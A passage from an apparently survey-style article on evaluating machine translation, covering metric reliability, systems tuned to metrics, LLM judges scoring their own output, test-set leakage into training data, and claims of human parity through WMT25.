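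The change began in 2025, so the instructions added to the task in 2026 can't have caused it. They may have widened the judges' lead, because a judge can be given the instruction that a post should sound informal, while COMET and chrF can't use that instruction directly. chrF gets some indirect information when the reference follows the instruction, but CometKiwi doesn't because it uses no reference.

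Languages with little training data are a more serious problem for learned metrics. For example, the metrics that selected Russian text instead of Kazakh for Kanojia and colleagues gave high scores to fluent writing in a language with far more training data. The eight WMT26 directions include translation into Northern Sámi, Icelandic and Estonian.

But failing to notice the wrong language doesn't explain why chrF does better than CometKiwi. Lavie and colleagues used the F1 score to test how well metrics find catastrophic translations, those annotators scored below 10 out of 100. A metric gets a high F1 score only if it finds most of these translations and raises few false alarms. In English to Serbian, where some systems wrote in the Latin instead of the Cyrillic alphabet, CometKiwi scored 55 per cent and chrF 17 per cent. In English to Bhojpuri, CometKiwi scored 58 per cent and chrF 36 per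 cent. A second human annotator scored 86 per cent for Serbian and 78 per cent for Bhojpuri.

The best-supported explanation for COMET22's low score is that developers now train translation systems to score well on COMET and similar metrics. Lavie and colleagues repeated the system ranking using only systems unlikely to have done this, mostly general language models and public translation services:

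| Metric | SPA, all systems | SPA, selected systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |

COMET22 rose to BLEU's level, and chrF's lead over COMET22 shrank by four fifths. CometKiwi improved little, so it must have other weaknesses.

Some automatic metrics may be poor at separating good translations from very good ones. On the translations that WMT25 annotators rated best, Kanojia and colleagues found a correlation with human scores of only 0.07 for CometKiwi and 0.17 for xCOMET, compared with 0.50 for MetricX-24. The three metrics agreed closely with each other over a pool that included broken translations, because all of them can separate usable translations from broken ones. Strong systems now rarely produce broken translations in well-supported languages, so most of the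 test consists of the harder comparisons between good and very good translations.

### How large a difference must be

A metric that ranks most systems correctly may still be unreliable when two scores are close. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024), Kocmi, Zouhar, Federmann and Post therefore asked how large a score difference must be before people notice it. For each size of difference, they measured how often people preferred the same system as the metric. They found that this agreement rate varies less with test set size than a p-value does. With enough sentences, even a difference too small for readers to notice becomes statistically significant.

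Lavie and colleagues used the WMT25 data to calculate two thresholds for the difference in metric score between two systems. At the first, there is an 80 per cent chance that annotators would rank the systems the same way and that the difference in their ratings would be significant. At the second, there is an 80 per cent chance that a test on the metric's scores is significant.

| Metric | Confirmed by annotators | Significant on the metric |
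|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| chrF | 2.8 | 0.66 |
| spBLEU | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| COMET22, multiplied by 100 | 1.7 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 6.1 | 1.5 |

For BLEU, the gain at which annotators are likely to confirm an improvement is more than three times the gain needed for statistical significance. A gain of one BLEU point can therefore be statistically significant even though there is a good chance that annotators would not confirm it.

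Moving up one T5 size raised BLEU by more than 3 points only from Small to Base in German and French. Going from T5-Base all the way to T5-11B added less than 3 points in every language. The thresholds come from modern systems translating paragraphs, so they may not hold exactly for newstest2014, but they are a reason to doubt that readers would have noticed gains of less than 3 points.

The thresholds are also averages over many languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations of controlled quality and found that the same quality can get different scores in different languages. A language whose scores vary widely can therefore shift a WMT24++ average over 55 languages. *XQ-MEval* proposes aligning the languages' score distributions before averaging.

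### Optimising a system against a metric

One way developers can improve a translation system is reranking, in which they use a metric or judge model to select the best of several translations. Wu and colleagues did this in their WMT26 entry, and their prompt told the judge to ignore the translations' labels, order and length.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding selects the translation most similar to the others, using them as stand-ins for a reference. Suppose a metric gives translations A and B a similarity of 80, A and C 70, and B and C 55. The averages are 75 for A, 67.5 for B and 62.5 for C, so the program selects A. A translation with an unusual mistake usually isn't selected, because the others don't contain that mistake, but one with a common mistake can be. When Kanojia and colleagues applied a similar method to the best three candidates per document, the number of selected documents in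 the wrong language fell from 154 to 87. Some remained because several candidates sometimes shared the same wrong language.

A third way is to use the metric as a reward in reinforcement learning.

All these methods can produce better translations, but they raise the metric's score by more than the quality improves. A metric's score reflects a translation's quality plus some error, and the translation with the highest score is more likely than the others to have an error in its favour. If the same metric then evaluates the system, it repeats the error. For this reason, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* includes a warning about systems that use these methods.

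In that automatic ranking, Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair. Human annotators placed it clearly lower, according to the WMT25 findings by Kocmi and colleagues, so the automatic ranking did not show which system people rated best. This difference doesn't prove that the system was tuned to the metrics, because metrics can favour a system for other reasons.

In one documented case, Google used MetricX both as a reward in training TranslateGemma and as a metric in its final evaluation. Both MetricX and COMET, which was not a reward, scored the tuned 12-billion-parameter model above the larger untuned model that annotators mostly preferred. The COMET scores differed by only 0.4 points, far less than the 1.7-point difference that annotators would probably confirm. COMET and MetricX were also trained on some of the same WMT ratings, so tuning a model to one may raise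 its score on the other.

### When a judge also competes

An LLM judge may favour its own translations, or those of closely related models. At WMT25, the University of Amsterdam entered one model in both the translation task and the metrics task, so the model scored its own output.

*Hy-MT3* has a similar overlap, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is both one of the two TransRubric judges and a model under test. It has no part in the GEMBA scores. These are the leading WMT26 scores, all from models that reason before translating:

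| Model | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.57 | 83.46 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.34 | 83.51 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 89.49 | 81.73 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 89.46 | 83.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.19 | 81.27 |

DeepSeek leads by 1.23 points when it is one of the judges and trails Qwen3.8-Max by 0.05 points when it is not. Among models run without reasoning, it ranks fourth on TransRubric but ninth on GEMBA. Its reasoning version ranks first on TransRubric and fourth on GEMBA when scores are averaged across all four translation benchmarks in the report.

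This pattern is consistent with a judge overrating its own output, but doesn't prove it. The two metrics use different prompts and may measure different qualities, and DeepSeek does very well on both. Qwen3.8-Max may also benefit, since the other judge is an older Qwen model. Publishing each judge's scores separately would show whether the Qwen judge also ranks DeepSeek first.

An LLM judge may also favour machine-like text in general. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to judge the WMT26 translations without references. Machine output corrected by people ranked 1.3 on average, while human translations from scratch ranked 13.3. Differences between languages don't explain the gap, because in Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, where both kinds were available, the corrected versions ranked first and the human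 translations fifteenth. Kim and colleagues suggest that the corrected translations may be more polished, or that the judge may score translations lower when they depart from the structure of the source. Human scores that could settle the question weren't yet available.

### Held-out metrics and several judges

Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. A metric held out until the final evaluation meets this condition, and it is most useful if it also works differently from the training metric. For a system trained on MetricX, for example, chrF or a language-model judge is a better check than COMET.

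Averaging several metrics helps if they make different errors, but may not if they share a weakness or some of them are poor. In a test on WMT25 data by Kanojia and colleagues, MetricX-24 alone had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking of systems, while a combination of MetricX-24, CometKiwi and xCOMET had 0.26.

Some failures are easier to find with a separate check. Kanojia and colleagues added a language detector and lowered the score of any candidate that seemed to be in the wrong language, with a larger penalty when the detector was more confident. This removed all 154 wrong-language selections and hardly changed the average MetricX score. However, the detector wrongly flagged some correct Indonesian translations, which lowered their scores.

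### Combining metrics with a human sample

A metric doesn't have to replace annotators. In prediction-powered evaluation, the metric scores every segment, annotators score a random sample, and the sample corrects the metric's average:

estimated human score = metric average on all segments + average of (human score − metric score) on the sample

Suppose a judge gives a system an average score of 82 on 10,000 segments. Annotators score 100 of those segments and give an average of 77, while the judge's average on the same 100 is 83. The correction is −6, so the estimate for all 10,000 segments is 76. If a developer has tuned the system to the judge, the judge's scores will also be too high in the sample, so the correction removes the excess. Each system needs its own sample because the judge may overrate one system and underrate another.

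The method also reduces the annotation needed if the metric follows human scores closely from segment to segment. If human scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 100 of them has a standard error of 2 points (20 ÷ √100). If the differences between human and metric scores have a standard deviation of only 10 points, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1 point. Without the metric, annotators would have to score about 400 segments to be as precise. If the differences vary more than the human scores themselves, adding the metric in this way makes the estimate less precise.

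Gao and colleagues propose comparing metrics by how much human annotation they save. The saving shows how useful a metric's agreement with human judgement is in practice, which a correlation of 0.6 does not. This measure also favours metrics that are accurate on single segments, where many LLM judges were weak in 2025.

The sample has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. At WMT25, annotators judged only the half of the inputs that the systems had translated most differently, because these are the most useful for telling which system is better. A correction calculated from those inputs might not hold for the other half. The annotators' errors also carry over into the estimate, so hurried or inexperienced annotators would correct the metric in the wrong direction.

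## Test sets that leak into training data

Researchers call it contamination or leakage when a model's training data includes the reference translations it is tested against. The model's score is then a poor guide to how well it will translate new text. Leakage usually happens by accident, because developers train language models on large parts of the web, where WMT publishes its test sets. Human annotators can correct a metric that overrates a system, but they can't tell from a good translation whether the reference was in the training data.

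### How test text gets into the training data

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, describe two ways for a test set to enter a web crawl. The test set's builders may have taken its text from the web, or someone may upload the finished set later, for example to a code repository. Both apply to WMT, because most of its news articles were online before the organisers selected them, and the organisers publish the finished set after each round.

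Developers also sometimes train on test material deliberately. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the documented fine-tuning data of the multilingual model Bloomz includes FLORES-200, the successor to FLORES-101.

The effect depends on which parts of the test the model has seen. For English to German, there are four cases:

| What the model saw | How this can happen |
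|---|---|
| Source only | The crawl contains the English article that the organisers chose |
| Target only | The crawl contains a German article that the organisers used as a reference |
| Both sides, apart | The crawl contains the English and German test files as separate documents |
| Aligned pair | The crawl contains a file with each English sentence next to its German translation |

Training data gives a model both the test input and the expected output only if it contains the source sentence aligned with its reference translation. The references alone can leak even if nobody copies the test set. For example, half of newstest2014 was originally written in the target language, so the references in that half are ordinary news articles that were already on the web.

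### Searching for shared word sequences

Developers usually look for leaks by searching the training data for n-grams from the test set, but the rules differ in how much text has to match. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) treats an example as potentially leaked if it shares a single 13-gram with GPT-3's training data. PaLM's threshold was 70 per cent of an example's 8-grams, according to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023). *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) flags an example if the longest matching passage covers more than 70 per cent of the source or the reference.

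Suppose a test sentence has 20 tokens and a web page quotes 15 of them in a row. The GPT-3 rule flags the sentence. The PaLM rule doesn't, because the quotation contains only 8 of the sentence's 13 different 8-grams, or 62 per cent. The third rule flags it, because the longest match covers 75 per cent of the sentence. Two developers using different rules can therefore report different leakage rates for the same data.

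All three rules miss paraphrases and new translations of the test text. They also wrongly flag stock phrases. When Kocyigit and colleagues searched their own training data, the few examples that matched on both the source and target sides were mostly simple sentences such as "I give this book 10 stars!" A search also requires access to the training data, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

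### Ordinary translations on the web

A model can learn to translate from web text without seeing any test material. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched the 780 billion tokens of PaLM's training data for text in English and any of 44 other languages. They split the data into passages of up to 2,048 tokens and found that 1.4 per cent were bilingual. In a sample of 100 English-French passages, more than half contained no translation. Some quoted a foreign title, for example, and others had unrelated text in two languages on one page. But 0.34 per cent of all passages included at least one translated sentence, for a total of more than 30 million translation pairs.

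These pairs were good enough to train a translation system. Briakou and colleagues trained a French-to-English system on 3.3 million of them, and it scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of WMT training pairs.

Researchers trained small versions of PaLM with and without the passages containing translations, which made up about 0.5 per cent of the training examples. For translation into English from the four languages with the most data, removing these passages lowered the zero-shot score of a 1-billion-parameter model from 12.5 to 5.1 BLEU. The score of an 8-billion-parameter model fell only from 24.0 to 22.2.

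PaLM had seen millions of translations in its training data, even though nobody had deliberately trained it to translate. A translation pair is leaked only if it is in the test set. A model that learned from other pairs still has to apply what it learned to the test sentences, as T5 did after fine-tuning on WMT training pairs. PaLM's exposure to translations does change what its zero-shot score means, because the score doesn't show how well a model translates without having seen examples.

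### What the checks on GPT-3, PaLM and T5 found

OpenAI tried to remove test material from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. OpenAI therefore compared scores on each full test set with scores on the examples that had no match in the training data. It flagged 25 per cent of the WMT16 German-to-English test and measured an effect of 1 to 2 BLEU points. It inspected the flagged examples and found that none appeared in the training data with its translation, and that most matches were snippets of news in one language.

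*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless lists WMT16 as contaminated for GPT-3, because it counts any overlap above zero. It also lists WMT16 for FLAN, a Google model fine-tuned to follow instructions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), by FLAN's developers, reports that 14 per cent of the German-English examples matched text in the training data. Translating into English, FLAN scored 38.7 BLEU on the examples without a match and 38.6 on the full set. A listing is therefore a reason to examine a score more closely, but doesn't show that the score is inflated.

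The unmatched examples may simply be harder, so a lower score on them doesn't prove inflation either. *Prompting PaLM for Translation* (2022) tests this by comparing PaLM with Google Translate, which had reportedly not trained on any WMT test set. The paper flags references that share 15 consecutive tokens with PaLM's training data, a method from the original PaLM paper. It flags 31 per cent of the English references in the 2014 French-English test, 20 per cent in the 2016 German-English test and about 2 per cent in the 2021 tests.

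| Test, into English | System | All examples | No match | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, 2016 | PaLM | 46.1 | 43.5 | 54.9 |
| German, 2016 | Google Translate | 47.6 | 45.5 | 55.3 |
| French, 2014 | PaLM | 43.0 | 41.3 | 45.4 |
| French, 2014 | Google Translate | 43.1 | 42.1 | 44.8 |

For German, PaLM's BLEU score falls by 2.6 points when the matching examples are removed, similar to the gaps in the original PaLM paper. But Google Translate's score also falls by 2.1 points, so overlap explains only about 0.5 points of PaLM's drop. The corresponding figure for French is 0.7 points. GPT-3's drop of 1 to 2 points may also be partly due to harder remaining examples, since its developers had no such comparison to rule this out.

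The PaLM check searched only for references, on the assumption that the training data contained no substantial amount of translated text. Briakou and colleagues later found a substantial amount. The check would still have flagged a leaked source-reference pair, but it couldn't distinguish the pair from an English-only news article that contained the reference text.

There is less evidence about C4, T5's pretraining corpus. Dodge and colleagues searched it for exact copies of test examples and found, for instance, 15 per cent of the reference summaries in a news summarisation test, but their published results don't include a WMT set. Sainz and colleagues list 35 test sets with reported leaks in C4. None are from WMT, but a set may be missing because nobody reported it. Neither audit shows whether C4 contains newstest text.

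A serious leak of WMT test sets into T5's training data is unlikely. T5 was tested on translation from English into German, French and Romanian, and its developers kept only pages that were almost certainly English in its pretraining corpus, C4. This filter would have excluded most pages containing the reference translations, though C4 could easily contain the English source texts.

### Leaking a test on purpose

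Kocyigit and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by deliberately adding test examples to the training data. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, of which 60 per cent were English text, 35 per cent text in other languages and 5 per cent translation pairs from WMT's training data. Before adding anything, they searched this data and found that about 10 per cent of their test examples were already there, mostly with only the source or only the translation matching. They removed 681 examples from the WMT23 test set, leaving 9,491, and 900 from FLORES, leaving 2,136.

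They then created 42 versions of the leak for each model size, varying three things:

- **Content:** the source alone, the reference alone, or the aligned pair in the same format as the test prompt.
- **Timing:** after 30, 60 or 90 per cent of training, or spread evenly between 30 and 90 per cent.
- **Copies:** 1, 10 or 100 of each example.

To save computation, the researchers started each version from a saved copy of the uncontaminated model, and otherwise kept the training data and its order the same. They added WMT23 examples but no WMT24 examples, so that they could separate inflated scores from real improvement. Test pairs are also good translations, so a model can learn something useful from them, but an improvement on WMT23 that doesn't carry over to WMT24 is inflation.

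Leaking aligned source-target pairs into the training data raised WMT23 scores by up to about 9 BLEU for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one. On average, the effect was 2.5 times as large for the larger model. The table shows English-to-German BLEU scores when the leak came after 90 per cent of training.

| Copies of each pair | 1 billion, WMT23 | 8 billion, WMT23 | 1 billion, WMT24 | 8 billion, WMT24 |
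|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.71 | 30.95 | 17.39 | 24.01 |
| 1 | 23.37 | 34.34 | 18.43 | 25.13 |
| 10 | 25.60 | 40.64 | 18.64 | 25.87 |
| 100 | 28.70 | 47.55 | 19.19 | 26.14 |

With 100 copies, the larger model gained 16.6 points on the leaked test but only 2.1 on the clean one. Even a single copy added 3.4 points on WMT23, compared with 1.1 on WMT24.

Leaking only one side had a small and inconsistent effect. One hundred copies of the English sources raised the larger model's score by 0.1 points, and 100 copies of the German references raised it by 2.2. The 2.2-point gain may not be pure chance, since the model's WMT24 score didn't rise, but it is far below the 16.6 points from aligned pairs. Kocyigit and colleagues also added both sides as separate examples. This inflated scores more than the references alone did but less than aligned pairs did, and the effect was larger when the two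 sides were in the same training batch.

The timing of a leak affected how much it inflated the final score. After an early leak of 100 copies, the larger model's German-to-English score jumped to about 70 BLEU, then fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. Without a leak, it scored 33.6. Later leaks caused smaller jumps but left higher final scores. Leaks spread evenly through training caused no sharp jump but inflated the final score most. This is also the most realistic case, because developers usually shuffle their training data.

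A leak helps only if the model already has some knowledge of the language. Kocyigit and colleagues deliberately kept Achinese, Wolof and Yoruba text out of the training data. When they then leaked 100 copies of FLORES pairs in these languages, the larger model's scores for translation into English stayed below 2 BLEU. Among the languages the models did know, leaks improved translation out of English more than translation into English, although the models were weaker at translating out of English.

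Contamination also raised scores on MetricX, a learned metric, though the difference between the two model sizes was smaller than on BLEU. With 100 late copies, the average gain over 13 WMT23 directions was 5.2 BLEU for the smaller model and 14.6 for the larger one, compared with 1.6 and 2.2 points on MetricX. Kocyigit and colleagues suggest that the limited range of the MetricX scale explains the smaller difference.

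The study ran each condition only once, so its results for individual languages are uncertain. Its largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the effect may not keep growing in larger models.

### When leakage looks like a benefit of size

Suppose one model is eight times as large as another, but both would score 30.0 BLEU on unseen text. Both were trained on a web crawl that contains the aligned test pairs. If the leak adds 1.5 points to the smaller model's score and 2.5 times as much, or 3.75 points, to the larger one's, they score 31.5 and 33.75. The developer would then report a gain of 2.25 points from size, although the larger model translates no better. On a recent WMT set, a gain of that size would normally be statistically significant.

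In the English-to-German results above, the leak likewise exaggerates a real difference between the models. The larger model leads by 9.2 points on WMT23 without a leak, 11.0 with one leaked copy of each pair, 15.0 with ten copies, and 18.9 with 100. Its lead on WMT24 hardly changes, from 6.6 points without the leak to 7.0 with 100 copies. A scaling law fitted to the WMT23 scores of models trained on the leaked pairs would therefore overstate the benefit of model size.

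Briakou and colleagues found the opposite pattern for incidental translations, which the smaller model depended on more. So if a lead grows with model size on an old test but not on a new one, leaked test pairs are a more likely explanation than ordinary bilingual text.

Leakage probably doesn't explain why GPT-3's translation scores rose with size. Its developers found no aligned pairs among the test examples flagged for overlap with the training data. Across their benchmarks, removing flagged examples changed small models' scores about as much as large models' scores. Outsiders usually can't check this for newer models.

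### Leaks that spread to other languages

FLORES contains the same sentences in about 200 languages, so a leak in one translation direction can affect others. Tan and colleagues tested Bloomz, which has about 7 billion parameters, on FLORES translation between 15 languages. It scored between 40 and 90 BLEU when translating into eight of them, including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. On two other test sets, its scores from English into these three languages were close to zero. It had memorised the FLORES references but could not translate other text into those languages.

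Tan and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on FLORES pairs between English and ten other languages to test whether it would reuse memorised references in translation directions it had not been trained on. BLEU rose by up to 16 points for most pairs that did not include English, although the model had never seen those sentences paired. COMET fell for nearly all directions, probably because the model translated worse where it had not memorised the answer.

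The source didn't have to match the test set's wording either, since Bloomz still scored 62 BLEU into Tamil when Tan and colleagues paraphrased the Vietnamese sources. Replacing all the names in a source lowered Bloomz's scores by 10 to 20 points, and Tan and colleagues recommend this as a test for memorisation. However, the Llama model that had not been trained on FLORES also lost about 10 points because the references still contained the old names, so only the drop beyond that is evidence of memorisation.

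Kocyigit and colleagues found that leaking references alone did little. The results above probably differ because Bloomz and Llama had seen each reference paired with at least one source. Another version of that source, even in a different language, can then be enough for the model to reproduce the reference. WMT24++ also has the same texts in many languages, so it is probably vulnerable to the same problem.

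### Repeated targets in hieroglyphic texts

References can also leak because the texts are repetitive. In 2024, De Cao and colleagues reported 61.5 BLEU for translating Egyptian hieroglyphs into German. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (Toutou, Harb and Basta, 2026) reports a score of 37.0 from running the published model, and also reports that 16 of the 50 German test references (32 per cent) occurred in the training data. Thirteen of these were stock medical instructions such as "Werde fein zermahlen" ("be finely ground").

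Across five models, the 16 leaked examples scored 29 to 47 BLEU higher than the other 34, partly because short formulas are easy to translate. The five models scored 6 to 10 points higher on the full test than on the 34 clean examples, which is a better guide to how much the leak inflated the overall score. The leak doesn't explain the original score of 61.5, since Toutou and colleagues used the same public test data and their best model reached only 47.3.

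Every document in the test set also had sentences in the training set, so Toutou and colleagues removed those documents from training. The score on the leaked examples fell less than expected, from 77.9 to 73.3, because half of the references also occurred in other documents. For example, "Werde gekocht" ("be boiled") occurs 87 times in the training data.

Whether such examples belong in a test depends on the test's purpose. They belong if the test is meant to show how well a model would translate a new medical papyrus for a historian, because the papyrus will contain the same formulas. A researcher testing whether the model can read unfamiliar sentences should leave them out or report the results on them separately.

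### How far the defences go

WMT's main defence is to use new texts each year and to withhold the references until systems have submitted their translations. A model that has already seen a news article from the test has normally seen only the source text, and source-only leaks had little effect in the controlled study. The two Japanese stories from 1938 and 1942 in the WMT25 test were more exposed, because published translations of older texts may already exist. Running a commercial model also sends the sources to its developer, but not the references.

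This protection ends when the organisers publish the set. After that, a developer can avoid leakage by using a model whose training data ends before the publication date. This is becoming impractical for WMT24++ and FLORES, because most new models have later cutoffs. The cutoff also has to apply to every stage of training, because a model pretrained on text from before 2024 may still be fine-tuned on the WMT24 references.

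Researchers can also check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on an old test set and a new one. Test sets differ in difficulty, so a lower score on the new set is weak evidence by itself. Researchers also need scores from a second model that finished training before the old set came out. If the newer model leads this older model by 6 points on the old set and by 2 on the new set, up to 4 points of its lead on the old set may come from leakage. The comparison works best if both sets contain similar texts, so WMT26, with its instructions and file formats, is a poor match for newstest2014.

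Methods for detecting leaks in models with undisclosed training data often disagree. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies flagged all seven models they tested on FLORES. Its own analysis used STAMP (Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), which checks whether a model does better on the original text than on paraphrases, and flagged only 1.2 per cent of the combinations of model and language. The two results come from different models and measure different things. STAMP may also miss some leaks, since paraphrased sources still triggered memorised references in Bloomz, and it is less reliable in languages where the paraphrases are poor.

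Developers could check for contamination much more thoroughly, since they can search their own training data. But 20 of the 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 that Uppadhyay and colleagues examined included no contamination analysis, and developers reported no results for any of the eight closed models. A closed model's high score on WMT24++ or FLORES could therefore come from good translation or from memorised references. A high score in a blind WMT round is much stronger evidence of good translation.

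Test data can also leak into the training data of the metrics and LLM judges that score translations. Developers train COMET and MetricX on past WMT judgements, so the training data may include an older test's sources and references, along with human scores for other systems' translations. An LLM judge may have been trained on the same material from the web. This doesn't automatically favour one new model over another, but it can make the metric look more accurate on that test than it would be on new text, even if nobody has tuned the translation system to the metric. Researchers can avoid the problem with trained metrics by choosing one trained on ratings from other years. For a closed LLM judge, they again depend on what its developer discloses.

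## Claims that machine translation matches humans or is solved

Developers have long claimed that machine translation is approaching human quality. Toral and colleagues recount several such claims in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018). Google wrote in 2016 of "bridging the gap" between human and machine translation. In 2018, Microsoft reported "human parity" for Chinese news, and SDL said it had "cracked" Russian to English. Whether a study finds parity depends on which texts it uses, who translated them, who judges the translations, and what counts as a difference.

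### Chinese to English news in 2018

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) tested Microsoft's system on the WMT 2017 news set and defined parity in two ways. In the everyday sense, a machine achieves parity if a bilingual person considers its translation as good as a human's. In the statistical sense, which they could test, it achieves parity if the quality scores of human and machine translations show no significant difference over a whole test set.

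By that definition, the system matched professional translators. It also scored significantly higher than non-professionals recruited online, so the choice of human translators alone determines whether the system equals or beats people. Bilingual crowd workers judged the translations one sentence at a time. About half of the Chinese source texts had been translated from English news.

Two replies appeared in August 2018. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators whether Microsoft's output or a human translation was better. The translators saw either single sentences or whole documents and made about 200 judgements under each condition.

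| Question | Text shown | Preferred human | Preferred machine | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which keeps the meaning better? | Sentences | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Which keeps the meaning better? | Documents | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Which is better English? | Sentences | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Which is better English? | Documents | 50% | 22% | 29% |

When the translators judged single sentences for meaning, the machine's lead was not significant, which is consistent with Microsoft's result. When they judged whole documents, they significantly preferred the human version. Some errors show up only in context. If a system translates a company's name in two different ways, each sentence looks fine alone, but a reader of the article will think there are two companies.

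In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral and colleagues examined the original language of the texts, the judges' expertise, and context. When they used only texts first written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. The half of the test that was first written in English had hidden this difference, because translated text is easier to translate back. Professional translators also agreed with each other more than non-experts did and were better at telling human and machine translations apart.

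The critics then collaborated on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), which found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations than in Microsoft's output. It recommends that researchers use professional translators as judges, show them whole documents, ask about fluency as well as accuracy, use texts originally written in the source language, and avoid heavily editing the human translations for fluency, which can make them less accurate.

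*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) applied similar criticisms to the 2019 WMT round, where machines were claimed to match or outperform humans in three translation directions. In an evaluation with more context and more proficient judges, only the claim of parity for English to German held up, which shows that a machine could meet the critics' standard.

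### How translated sources changed WMT rankings

Translated sources were also a problem in languages other than Chinese. In *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019), Mike Zhang and Antonio Toral examined 17 translation directions from three years of WMT. Human evaluators scored systems higher on translated sources than on original texts. In some directions, removing the translated sources also changed how the systems ranked.

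Translated source text inflated systems' results more in directions where machine translation was weaker. WMT had switched to test sets originally written in the source language by the time it published the 2019 results, so this objection applies to older sets such as newstest2014 and newstest2017 but not to the recent rankings.

### Why finding no difference does not show equality

A significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if two translations were equally good. If they would not be, the translations may be equally good, or the study may have been too small to detect the difference. In the first row of the table from Läubli and colleagues, when judges stated a preference, they chose the human translation 45 per cent of the time. With about 190 stated preferences, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 38 to 53 per cent, so the true figure could reflect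 a clear preference for the machine or a slight one for the human.

The statistical definition of "parity" gives developers the wrong incentive, because they are more likely to find parity if they test fewer texts and use less careful judges.

An equivalence test avoids the problem. Researchers first decide how large a difference would matter, for example 2 points out of 100. They claim parity only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2. A small or noisy study fails this test because its interval is too wide.

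At WMT26, for example, Kanojia and colleagues entered their pseudo-references, which are selected machine translations, as a competing system. On 437 news segments, annotators scored these 0.3 points higher than machine translations that people had corrected, with an interval from −2.0 to +2.6. The difference is not significant, but the result would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. It would pass with a margin of 3, so researchers have to choose the margin before they see the scores.

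The result can also depend on how researchers average the scores. Across all texts except speech, the pseudo-references were 2.2 points behind the corrected translations when every segment counted equally, with an interval of −3.7 to −0.7, which excludes zero. When every document counted equally, the gap was 1.0 point, with an interval of −4.1 to +1.9. The same annotations therefore support a claim of parity under Microsoft's definition when averaged by document and refute it when averaged by segment.

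### Human translations in the rankings from 2022 to 2024

WMT has often had annotators judge a human reference alongside the systems without telling them which is which. *REBEAL* (2026) compiled the rankings of these references in the rounds where professionals marked errors with MQM. In 2022 and 2023, the reference came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, the four references in three language pairs came second, sixth, eighth and ninth.

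General language models entered the competition during the same period. In 2023, they did well in most language pairs, but only two entries used them. Test suites, extra test sets aimed at particular difficulties, showed that GPT-4 was good with informal online text and weaker with legal text and at handling the speaker's gender. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the winning cluster in nine of 11 language pairs, but the organisers concluded that machine translation was not solved.

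Better systems alone can't explain why the references fell in the 2024 rankings, because the references varied greatly in quality. According to *REBEAL*, the share of reference segments with at least one marked error ranged from 18.6 per cent in the best set to 86.7 per cent in the worst. Every set included references that added content that wasn't in the source. A system can outrank a reference with errors in most segments without being better than a careful translator.

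### Difficulty sampling at WMT25

When most translations are nearly perfect, a test can't separate good systems from very good ones. Cohere's team had this problem when training North Small Translate. Kocmi and colleagues report that after the first training stage, the model made no major errors in over 90 per cent of the training documents.

For WMT25, the organisers therefore selected harder texts. According to the findings paper by Kocmi and colleagues, they used a neural network that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it. They averaged the paragraph scores for each document and kept the hardest documents. They then read the selected texts and removed garbled ones, which are also hard to translate. For the speech portion, the sampling discarded 90 per cent of the clips, and the manual check removed about two thirds of the rest.

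The WMT25 organizers applied this method to news, speech and social media, but had too little fiction, dialogue and school material to be selective. Annotators then judged only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most. Both steps remove easy text, so systems probably score lower on WMT25 than they would on everyday material.

The sampling may also favour human translators, because it selects texts on which machines are likely to do badly, and people do not always find these texts hard. Machine wins on this test are therefore more impressive, provided that the human translations were good.

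### Who won at WMT25

The organisers evaluated 60 systems, and annotators judged a selection of them in 16 language pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, alone or tied, in 14 of those pairs. When human translations were included in the ranking, it was in the winning cluster in ten.

Fifteen of the 16 pairs had a human translation to compare with Gemini's. Gemini's was significantly better in eight, statistically level in Chinese and Korean, and worse in five. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 13 of these pairs that annotators judged with ESA.

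| Language pair | Judges | Human translation | Best system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | Translators | 87.5 | 77.6 | +9.9 |
| English to Estonian | Translators | 83.1 | 78.8 | +4.3 |
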